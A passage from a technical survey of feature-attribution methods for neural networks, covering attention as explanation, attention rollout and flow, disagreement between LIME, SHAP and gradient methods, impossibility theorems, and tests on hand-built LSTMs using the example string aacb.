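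Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations is no objection, and the way to test a heatmap is to ask people. If it has to be faithful, they consider Jain and Wallace's approach valuable in principle, and their own adversarial models are a reason for caution. This distinction is fair, but most people who look at a heatmap to find out why a network gave its answer want a faithful explanation.

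### Why not use saliency?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, noticed that researchers on both sides of the debate mostly wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to answer that question. They follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe a single point in between, after information from different words has already mixed. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which weakens the usual practical argument for attention, that it requires no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients.

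In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to keep attention weights low on forbidden words, although the networks demonstrably relied on those words. A developer could use this method to hide a model's dependence on, say, a person's gender. The experiment also bears on the reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter, because the misleading weights came from trained networks.

The case for saliency is strong for this purpose, although the previous section showed that gradients have faults too. Gradients should fade less for early words here, because an attention layer connects the output directly to every hidden state. Bastings and Filippova still see studying what attention does inside a network as a legitimate goal in itself, and they cite a study in which people completed a task faster when they could see attention weights trained for that purpose.

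### The Diversity LSTM

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) proposes a reason why shuffling the weights often makes so little difference. The context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states, so if all the states point in nearly the same direction, every weighting gives nearly the same average. The paper measures this with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and their mean. Conicity is 1 if the states all point the same way, and about 0.94 for the four states of aacb in the example.

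In LSTMs trained on 14 tasks, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a "Diversity LSTM" by adding a penalty for conicity to the training objective, which lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary LSTM. It fell most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63 to 58 per cent.

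Attention agreed better with gradients in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose by 64.84 per cent on average, but a few tasks with very low starting values inflate this figure. On one question-answering task, for example, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70. The median relative gain was about 31 per cent, and the average correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The correlation fell, from 0.58 to 0.51, on only one task, which was judging whether one sentence follows from another.

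The choice of correlation measure also matters. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall's τ because it is sensitive to noise among unimportant words. For an ordinary LSTM on film reviews, they report a Pearson correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients, where Jain and Wallace had found a τ of 0.37. The networks and gradient calculations were not identical, but some of the disagreement Jain and Wallace found probably came from unimportant words.

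The Diversity LSTM also did better on other tests. Shuffling its attention weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and its labels changed after fewer removals. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11 per cent of the text but received 28.6 per cent of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1 per cent of the Diversity LSTM's. Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the task, although this is evidence only of plausibility.

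Like the modified LSTM in the previous section, the Diversity LSTM is a new network, so it can't explain one already in use. Moving attention weight between hidden states has a larger effect when the states differ more, but a state can be very different from its neighbours and still depend on earlier words. To recognise the example language, the state at the final b would still have to record whether an a came before it.

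### From one attention layer to many

A transformer computes many sets of attention weights, so there is no single set to display. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes weights from every position to the positions it can attend to. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 tables of weights for one text. The vectors in the upper layers mix information from several positions, so a high weight on position t near the top may have little to do with the word at t. Language models also direct a large share of attention to the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, an effect known as the attention sink.

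Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer. They also allow for the residual connection, through which each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so that part of a position's content stays in place. If W is the table of averaged weights and I is the identity matrix, the corrected table is

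A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

**Attention rollout** multiplies the corrected tables of successive layers. Suppose a two-layer transformer reads ab. In layer 1, after the correction, the position of the a draws only on itself, while the position of the b draws 0.5 from each letter. In layer 2, the position of the b draws 0.1 from the position of the a and 0.9 from its own. The b seems nine times as important as the a if we look only at layer 2. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products for each letter, which gives the a 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 and the b 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

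**Attention flow** treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest amount that could pass between the final position and each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two paths to the a can carry 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is 0.6. The b scores 0.5. The scores need not sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural. They also tested DistilBERT, a compact pretrained language model, on a sentiment task. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations, which have the same range as Kendall's τ, for attention in the final layer.

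| Method | Small transformer, against word removal | Small transformer, against gradients | DistilBERT, against gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The improvement is large on the small transformer, but on DistilBERT the scores from all three methods are nearly unrelated to the gradients. Both methods use only the attention weights. They ignore what the vectors contain and how the layers between the attention steps transform them, and this may matter more in a pretrained model.

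*AtMan* (2023) also objects that rollout normally gives the same scores whichever output one wants to explain, and that flow takes too much computation for large language models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation for flow by 16.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has the same theoretical backing as SHAP. In their game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its members. They reasoned that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer aren't directly connected. A token would then add the same amount to any group it joined, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

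Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a mistake in this argument, which is that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the example above, the a alone can carry 0.6 and the b alone 0.5, but together they can carry only 1.0. The layer-1 position of the b could pass 0.5 to each letter, but it receives only 0.9 in total. An algorithm computing the flow for both letters at once has to take 0.1 from one of them, and the method doesn't determine which.

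Metzger and colleagues repair the proof by calculating each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the result is trivial. Any list of numbers, even random ones, would be Shapley values if a group's payoff were defined as the sum of its members' numbers. The repaired theorem is therefore no reason to trust attention flow over any other method.

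Even a repaired proof would not show that attention flows are SHAP scores. The payoff in this game is the total flow, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say, whereas in SHAP it is the network's output. A word that never affects the output must get a SHAP score of zero, but it can have a large attention flow.

### Language and time-series models in 2025 and 2026

The dispute remains unresolved, and in 2023 the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* judged it "unlikely to be resolved soon". Some researchers have since stopped asking whether raw weights are explanations and use them as components of other methods. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) considers this approach underexplored. It describes an existing method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, after setting negative gradients to zero, so that the scores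 depend on the output being explained. Serrano and Smith's results give some support to combining weights with gradients, since removing weights in order of weight times gradient often changed the label slightly sooner than removing them in order of gradient alone.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head of four language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The strongest change raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant benefit, the larger LLaMA model seemed to do worse, and in OPT-1.3B gains at short distances cancelled losses at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does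 but does little to determine it.

The evidence for this is limited. The increase in attention was confirmed only for tokens five places back, and the result for the larger LLaMA model comes from two runs. The increase was also the same for every head, so it doesn't rule out that particular heads matter a great deal.

A second experiment supports Dangal and Shakya's conclusion less than they suggest. They asked models to recall a name from earlier in a text, in competition with three other names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 per cent of trials and the smaller LLaMA model in 58.5 per cent. Attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B, so one would expect it to do better, yet they present this result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Stronger evidence against relying on average attention is that both models recalled names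 better at longer distances, where attention was weaker. Even this is uncertain, because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

Time-series researchers still report attention weights, often next to SHAP values. Stefenon, Matos-Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights*, use both to explain a forecasting model. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* does the same for a hospital model, but treats attention as an indication of the model's "focus", not as a measure of causal importance. Hertel and colleagues call the use of attention weights as importance scores controversial. They also note that the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a popular forecasting model, computes an importance weight for each feature, but the weight doesn't show how the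 feature affects the forecast. Ordinary attention weights have the same limitation because, like plain saliency, they have no sign.

Some recent papers test whether a new model's attention weights are faithful instead of assuming an answer. *CVTA* (2026), which introduces a model for irregularly timed measurements, follows Serrano and Smith in setting weights to zero and rescaling the rest. Removing the three variables with the highest weights made predictions substantially and consistently worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. That conclusion is too strong for this test, because removing the highest weight also usually affected Serrano and Smith's networks more than removing a random one, yet gradients still ranked the hidden states better than the weights did. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) makes a more demanding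 comparison by scoring attention alongside TimeSHAP and other methods on the same hospital prediction task.

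## How far the local methods disagree, and why

Attribution methods often explain the same prediction by the same network differently. On LSTMs that classify film reviews, some pairs of methods rank the words almost identically, while on a small transformer most pairs barely agree. Some of this disagreement comes from calculation errors, but some is harmless, because the methods measure different things or the agreement metric exaggerates small differences.

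### Measurements on text classifiers

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention weights with five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT resembles LRP, but it passes back the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input. Grad-SHAP estimates SHAP values by adapting integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP does so by adapting DeepLIFT.

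Neely and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention, of the same design as Jain and Wallace's, and fine-tuned DistilBERT. Two of the five datasets contain film reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other or whether two questions are duplicates. For 500 test texts from each dataset, they calculated Kendall's τ between the methods' rankings of all the words. The table shows the lowest and highest dataset averages. In it, "attention" means the raw weights for the LSTM and attention rollout for DistilBERT.

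| Methods compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the others | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.25 to 0.87 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

The average τ between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs of methods that share a calculation, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP. Attention's average τ with the other methods was 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another, so its low correlations there are not a reason to trust it less than the others. On the LSTM, the five other methods agreed with one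 another much better on film reviews than on pairs of texts, but their average agreement with attention was about the same on both.

Agreement also varies widely from text to text, which these averages don't show. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same measurements, reports an average τ of 0.50 between LIME and integrated gradients on the LSTM's short film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

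An appendix adds attention flow on DistilBERT for the four datasets with texts short enough for the calculation to be practical. Attention flow's average τ ranged from 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and from 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP, although researchers have presented all three methods as Shapley explanations. This low agreement isn't surprising, because attention flow's Shapley values, where they hold at all, divide the flow of attention rather than the network's output. The disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is more troubling, since both are supposed to estimate SHAP values for the same output.

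### What data scientists count as disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. Only one thought the sizes of scores were directly comparable across methods.

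Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The last two measures compare how the explanations rank a set of features that the user selects, using Spearman's correlation and the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order.

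One of the models Krishna and colleagues used was an LSTM that sorts news into four topics. They compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which they describe as disagreement on over 90 per cent of the top words. That overstates the disagreement, because rank agreement can be almost zero even when two methods pick the same 11 words, if one list is shifted by a single place. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for gradients and gradient × input, compared with an average of about 0.25 for random lists.

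Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for a network that predicts defendants' risk of reoffending. Participants saw some disagreement in nearly all the pairs, though the pairs were chosen to cover different levels of it. In 86 per cent of responses, people either settled the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

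People also can't reliably tell from one network which methods will agree on the next. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 LSTMs on the same news data, changing only the random starting weights. For each network, they ranked ten pairs of methods by how many top words the two methods shared. The rankings from different networks had an average rank correlation (τ) of 0.67. This figure is probably too high because it excludes correlations that were not statistically significant.

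### The example string side by side

The string aacb helps show where such differences come from. The scores below are for accepting it, and all are exact. The attention rows use the two-cell LSTM from the previous section, and the others use the three-state automaton. The last column gives each row's Kendall's τ with SHAP, corrected for ties. SHAP is only a reference point here, and its scores are not assumed to be the right answer.

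| Method | First a | Second a | c | b | τ with SHAP, baseline c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, baseline c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| SHAP, baseline c | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| SHAP, random letters | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Plain saliency | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 | −0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined |
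| Integrated gradients, baseline cccc | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| LRP, products split equally | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Attention, one weighting | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Attention, another weighting | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Plain saliency ranks the b last and SHAP ranks it first. Neither is wrong, because saliency measures sensitivity and SHAP measures contribution. The same split appears in trained networks. When Krishna and colleagues compared methods on data about defendants, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but agreement between the two groups was poor.

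The two rows for integrated gradients differ only in the baseline. The c gets as much credit as the b when the baseline is zeros, and none when it is cccc. Studies of disagreement also use different baselines. Neely and colleagues used a padding token for methods that needed a baseline, while Müller and colleagues used zeros, so their results are not strictly comparable.

Occlusion and SHAP disagree when inputs are redundant. If a string contains two a's and either is enough to produce the model's output, occlusion gives both a's zero credit, while SHAP divides the credit between them. Each additional copy reduces every copy's share under SHAP, so a word repeated many times can rank below a less important word that occurs once.

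Redundancy also causes disagreement between networks. If two sensors always move together, one network may learn to use the first and an equally accurate network the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, where a complete ranking orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking must place the first sensor higher for one network and the second higher for the other, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid the contradiction is to rank the two sensors as tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

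**Approximation error** causes none of the differences in the table, but it can be large in trained networks. Müller and colleagues ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text and measured the Euclidean distance between the resulting lists of scores. With 25 samples, the default in the software they used, the average distance was about 65,000, although the scores were supposed to explain a probability between 0 and 1. An average text has 43 words, and a regression with 25 samples can't determine 43 scores, but this can't be the whole reason because 100 samples gave even worse results. With 300 samples the distance was still 0.95, compared with 0.01 for LIME. Müller and colleagues considered 300 samples sufficient and used that number when comparing methods, so some of the disagreement they found with KernelSHAP is probably noise.

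Sampling may also explain a puzzling result in Neely and colleagues' data. Grad-SHAP estimates an average gradient from randomly chosen points between a baseline and the input. With a single baseline and enough points, it should nearly match integrated gradients. It did for the LSTM on film reviews, where τ was at least 0.94, but for DistilBERT τ never exceeded 0.55. If the baselines were the same, much of the disagreement on DistilBERT must come from error in one or both calculations.

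### How the measure affects the result

Kendall's τ can be low even when two methods agree on the most important words, because noise in the ranking of the other words lowers it. Suppose two methods rank the words of a 20-word sentence, putting the same two words on top in the same order and ranking the other 18 at random. They agree on the 37 word pairs that contain a top word, but their agreements and disagreements on the other 153 pairs cancel out on average, so τ would be about 37/190, or 0.19. That is higher than the average τ for DistilBERT. In one film review that Neely and colleagues reproduce, the average τ across methods is only 0.01, although almost all the methods highlight the word "technically".

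Two measures of agreement can give opposite impressions of the same scores. In the chemical-plant study by Gravanis and colleagues, which used time series, SHAP and integrated gradients chose the same three variables for a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water: the reactor's temperature, the cooling-water valve and the cooling water's outlet temperature. Feature agreement for the top three is 1, and an engineer using either method would check the same part of the plant. But SHAP ranked the reactor's temperature first and integrated gradients ranked the valve first, so rank agreement is only 1/3.

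The number of features compared matters too. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) tests six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its measure, agreement@k, is the average share of methods that put a word in their top k, counting only words that at least one method puts there. For two methods that share o of their top k words, it equals k/(2k − o). Two methods with no words in common score 0.5 rather than 0, which makes agreement look higher than it is.

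With small k, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed far better than any other pair. As k grew, the pairs with low or medium agreement improved, but some of that is inevitable because longer random lists share more words. With 21 words, the average length in these data, two random top-three lists share one seventh of their words on average, and two random top-ten lists share nearly half. Kamp and colleagues also found the weakest agreement in pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient × input, whereas the gradient methods had agreed relatively well with one another on Krishna and colleagues' LSTM, so a rule of thumb from one model and one value of k may not hold for others.

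### Linear approximations over different neighbourhoods

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight common methods all approximate the network near one input with a simple linear model, whose coefficients are the scores. They attribute much of the disagreement to differences in two choices: the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which the linear model should match the network, and the loss, which measures how badly it fails to match. Each method picks the linear model with the lowest average loss over its neighbourhood. The table covers seven of the eight methods.

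| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the input with almost no noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | the input with a fixed amount of noise | slopes |
| Gradient × input | copies shrunk very slightly towards zero | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | copies shrunk towards zero by any amount | slopes |
| Occlusion | the input with one feature removed | outputs |
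| LIME and KernelSHAP | the input with random sets of features removed, each method with its own weights | outputs |

From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem, that no method can be accurate on every neighbourhood. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. If the network isn't linear, d is above zero. However well a method's linear model fits its own neighbourhood, its loss must reach at least d on some input, and the explanation fails in a neighbourhood built around that input.

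The string aacb is an example. Replacing any subset of its letters with c gives eight different strings. Occlusion's linear model starts at 0 and adds 1 for the b. It is right about every string in which c replaces just one letter, which are the strings it was built for. But it predicts 1 for cccb, which the automaton rejects. SHAP's linear model is closer for cccb, predicting 2/3, but it predicts 5/6 for cacb, where occlusion correctly predicts 1. No choice of scores keeps the error below 1/3 on all eight strings, because the two a's can stand in for each other and a sum can't express that.

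The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of the methods, because a benchmark that removes features favours methods that remove features. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

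Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that exactly recovers the network when the network is linear. For continuous inputs, this favours gradients, which return the weights of a linear model, over integrated gradients, which with a zero baseline return each weight multiplied by its input. The principle defines the correct explanation as the weights, which measure the model's sensitivity to each input. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know the weights, but a loan applicant who asks how much a low income hurt the application wants the income's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value.

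It also helps little with words or letters. Han and colleagues find that none of the eight methods meets their condition for discrete inputs with more than two values, and they suggest designing new methods. In the example, removing a letter always means replacing it with c, so none of the altered strings shows the effect of changing the first a to b.

### What complete and linear scores cannot establish

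Han and colleagues' theorem shows that every explanation fails somewhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result about the region right around the input. It concerns methods that are complete and linear, two properties that many people regard as strengths. A method is complete, in the paper's sense, if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

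People use such scores to answer questions about what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would raise the chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls.

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but have the same score. Suppose a model uses a single measurement, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0.

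1. Because the method is complete, the score must equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between.
2. Let the first model's output equal the measurement, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1. Its score is 1.
3. Let the second model's output rise from 0 to 1.2 as the measurement goes from 0 to 0.8, and then fall, passing through 1 when the measurement is 1. Its score is also 1.
4. Near the actual value, a small increase raises the first output and lowers the second. Anyone who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both models.

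Linearity extends this to models with many features, since a model may ignore all the others. The general theorem covers any two kinds of local behaviour and any score, provided that the baseline includes values outside the local region and the models can vary freely there, as even fairly small neural networks can. For any decision rule that uses the scores, the guaranteed rate of correct answers under one hypothesis can be no higher than the worst-case rate of mistakes under the other, and random guessing can achieve the same.

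The proof assumes continuous inputs, but something similar happens with strings. For aacb, SHAP with baseline c uses the model's output on only the eight strings mentioned above. Any two models that agree on those eight have the same SHAP scores for aacb, even if they differ on the other 73 strings of length four. One could accept bacb and the other reject it, so the scores can't show whether replacing the first a with a b would matter.

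The theorem concerns the worst case over all models that a network could represent, and the methods may do much better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. The methods had to identify whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images.

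These experiments show that it is unsafe to assume, as is common, that increasing a feature with a positive SHAP score would raise the output further. The scores may still be right about contribution, since a positive score means only that the feature's actual value raised the output compared with the baseline. Gradients had an advantage because the tests changed each feature by at most a tenth of its range. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that common local explanations reveal nothing new about an arbitrary model, but become informative if one can assume that the model is simple or robust.

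### Averaging, choosing by task and dynamic top-k

Averaging repeated runs of the same method reduces sampling error, but averaging different methods is harder to justify because the result doesn't measure what either method measures. For example, if the plain saliency and SHAP scores for aacb are each scaled to add up to 1, their average gives the c a score of 0.14, although replacing that c never changes the verdict.

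A third option is to average the scores over several retrained networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* treats this as a legitimate way to get stable results when features are redundant. The two sensors would then score about the same. This helps an engineer who wants to know which measurements carry information about a fault, but not someone who needs to know which sensor the installed network used.

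*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further by training the network itself so that different explanation methods agree about it. The resulting explanations may well be easier to use, but they describe a new network, so the approach can't settle a disagreement about an existing one. It also lets a developer adjust how much the methods agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an explanation is right.

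Kamp and colleagues try to improve how the methods are compared. Their dynamic top-k method selects a word if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the sentence's average. The number of selected words therefore varies, averaging 4.5 for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. People asked to mark the important words chose four on average. Compared with always selecting one word, the dynamic method raised agreement by 0.10 for gradient × input and 0.01 for integrated gradients. Compared with always selecting four, it raised agreement by only 0.02 and 0.01, and compared with more than five, there was no gain. Agreement tends to rise as more words are selected, which probably explains some of the improvement.

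Dynamic top-k can also miss important neighbours. In `aacb`, SHAP gives each `a` a score of 0.17, below the average of 0.25, so dynamic top-k would leave out both, and the explanation would not show that the string needs an `a`. The method may make the highlights tidier, but it doesn't resolve the differences between the underlying scores.

Choosing by task is the most convincing remedy, because it starts from the question the explanation has to answer. Often this makes attribution unnecessary. To find out whether replacing the first a in aacb would change a network's classification, one can run the network on bacb and cacb. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough direct queries will detect whether an output is sensitive to a feature, provided there is a limit on how fast the output can change. But the number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features that may change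 together. In their example with ten features, detecting an effect over 90 per cent of the time takes about 20,000 runs.

When explanations are meant to help people make decisions, researchers can measure directly whether they do. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings with help from a neural network. When they used the network to check their work afterwards, explanations improved their median performance by about 30 per cent compared with predictions alone. The explanations included the network's confidence and decision threshold as well as DeepLIFT scores, so the attributions may account for only part of the improvement. An explanation may also help people without accurately reflecting how the network works.

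### Whether agreement would show that the methods are right

Jain and Wallace used attention's low agreement with other methods as evidence against it, and later researchers used higher agreement as evidence that they had improved it. Neely and colleagues reject this way of evaluating explanations. They argue that several rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complicated model, and that no existing method should be treated as the standard. Their 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests instead, while their 2022 paper also suggests asking people whether explanations match their intuition. The second suggestion is riskier because an explanation can match people's intuition even if the network worked in some other way.

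Methods can also agree because they share a limitation. On aacb, occlusion agrees perfectly with gradient × (input − cccc), and both give the a's a score of 0, although the string needs at least one a. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both assign equal importance to all four letters, including the c. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. Some agreement therefore reflects the axioms the methods share and would occur whether or not those axioms suit the question.

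Disagreement is more informative when two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity. If Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP use the same baseline and still rank the words differently, at least one of them has estimated the SHAP values badly. When methods are designed to compute different quantities, neither agreement nor disagreement shows which one is faithful. Finding out requires testing them on a network for which we already know how the inputs determine the output.

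## Testing attribution on networks whose logic is known

Someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows which symbols it uses, which nobody can be sure of with a trained network. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four LSTMs this way and used them to test occlusion, saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. The LSTMs solve their tasks perfectly, so poor training can't explain a misleading heatmap.

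### Counters, an automaton and a stack

The simplest of the four networks decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It has a single cell whose gates are always open. Each a adds a fixed amount v to the cell, each b subtracts v, and the network outputs "true" if the cell holds at least v at the end.

The second task resembles the running example. A string of a's, b's, c's and d's is "true" if it contains ab, bc, cd or dc, with or without other letters in between. The string aacb is "true" only because its b comes after an a. Hao built two networks for this task. The counter network has seven cells. Four count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier letter. The input gate of the fifth cell lets a b through only if the first cell has already counted an a. After aacb, the cells hold 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0 times v, and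 the nonzero value in the fifth cell makes the answer "true".

The automaton network has one hidden unit for every pair of state and letter. For the three-state automaton of the running example, this design would need nine units. Exactly one is on after each letter, and it records both the current state and the letter just read. On aacb, the active units would be (q1, a), (q1, a), (q1, c) and (q2, b). Each step works as follows:

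1. The new letter proposes every unit that contains it. The final b proposes (q0, b), (q1, b) and (q2, b).
2. The previously active unit controls the input gates, which block every unit whose state isn't the correct next one. From q1, a b leads to q2, so only (q2, b) gets through.
3. The forget gates stay at practically 0 and clear the old contents of every cell.

The output layer then checks whether the active unit contains an accepting state. If all units are off, the network behaves as if it were in the initial state, which matters for occlusion.

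The fourth network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. Its cells store a stack of the brackets that are still open.

### What the methods highlight

Hao expected a letter in the pairs task to score above zero if it belonged to one of the four pairs, and zero otherwise. In aacb, both a's and the b should therefore score above zero. The table, based on Hao's descriptions and the published weights, shows which letters score above zero for the answer "true".

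| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | b | second a, c, b |
| Saliency | second a, c, b | b |
| Gradient × input | b | b |
| Integrated gradients | both a's, b | no clear pattern across strings |
| LRP | b | b |

Integrated gradients on the counter network is the only combination that highlights the right letters. With the published weights, its exact scores give each "a" about a quarter of the total and the "b" about half.

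Occlusion highlights the c in the automaton network because Hao removes a letter by replacing its vector with zeros. The network then proposes no unit and its forget gates clear the cells, which returns it to its initial state. Removing the c therefore makes the answer depend only on the final b, and the answer changes. A letter's score in this network shows whether the letters after it would, on their own, get a different answer from the full string, but people would not normally want to know this.

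LRP missed the a's in both networks because the a's act only through an input gate, and the rule Hao used gives gates no relevance. The same rule worked better on the bracket network, where LRP highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one and gave weaker scores to other open brackets. The three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero.

On the counting task, occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly gave positive scores to a's and negative scores to b's. Saliency scored every letter zero because Hao added up the slopes for the entries of each letter's vector, and the slopes for a and b are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The version of saliency described earlier, which uses the length of the vector of slopes, would not have given zero.

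Not all these results are errors. Occlusion gives the a's no credit in the counter network because either one is enough without the other, and knowing a network's logic doesn't determine how a score should treat such letters.

### The ablation test

Hao also compared the methods on the pairs task with a deletion test, which doesn't rely on expected heatmaps. The test starts with a string classified as "true", deletes the letter with the highest score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until none of the four pairs remains. The table gives the average share of the string deleted over 100 random strings, where lower is better.

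| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
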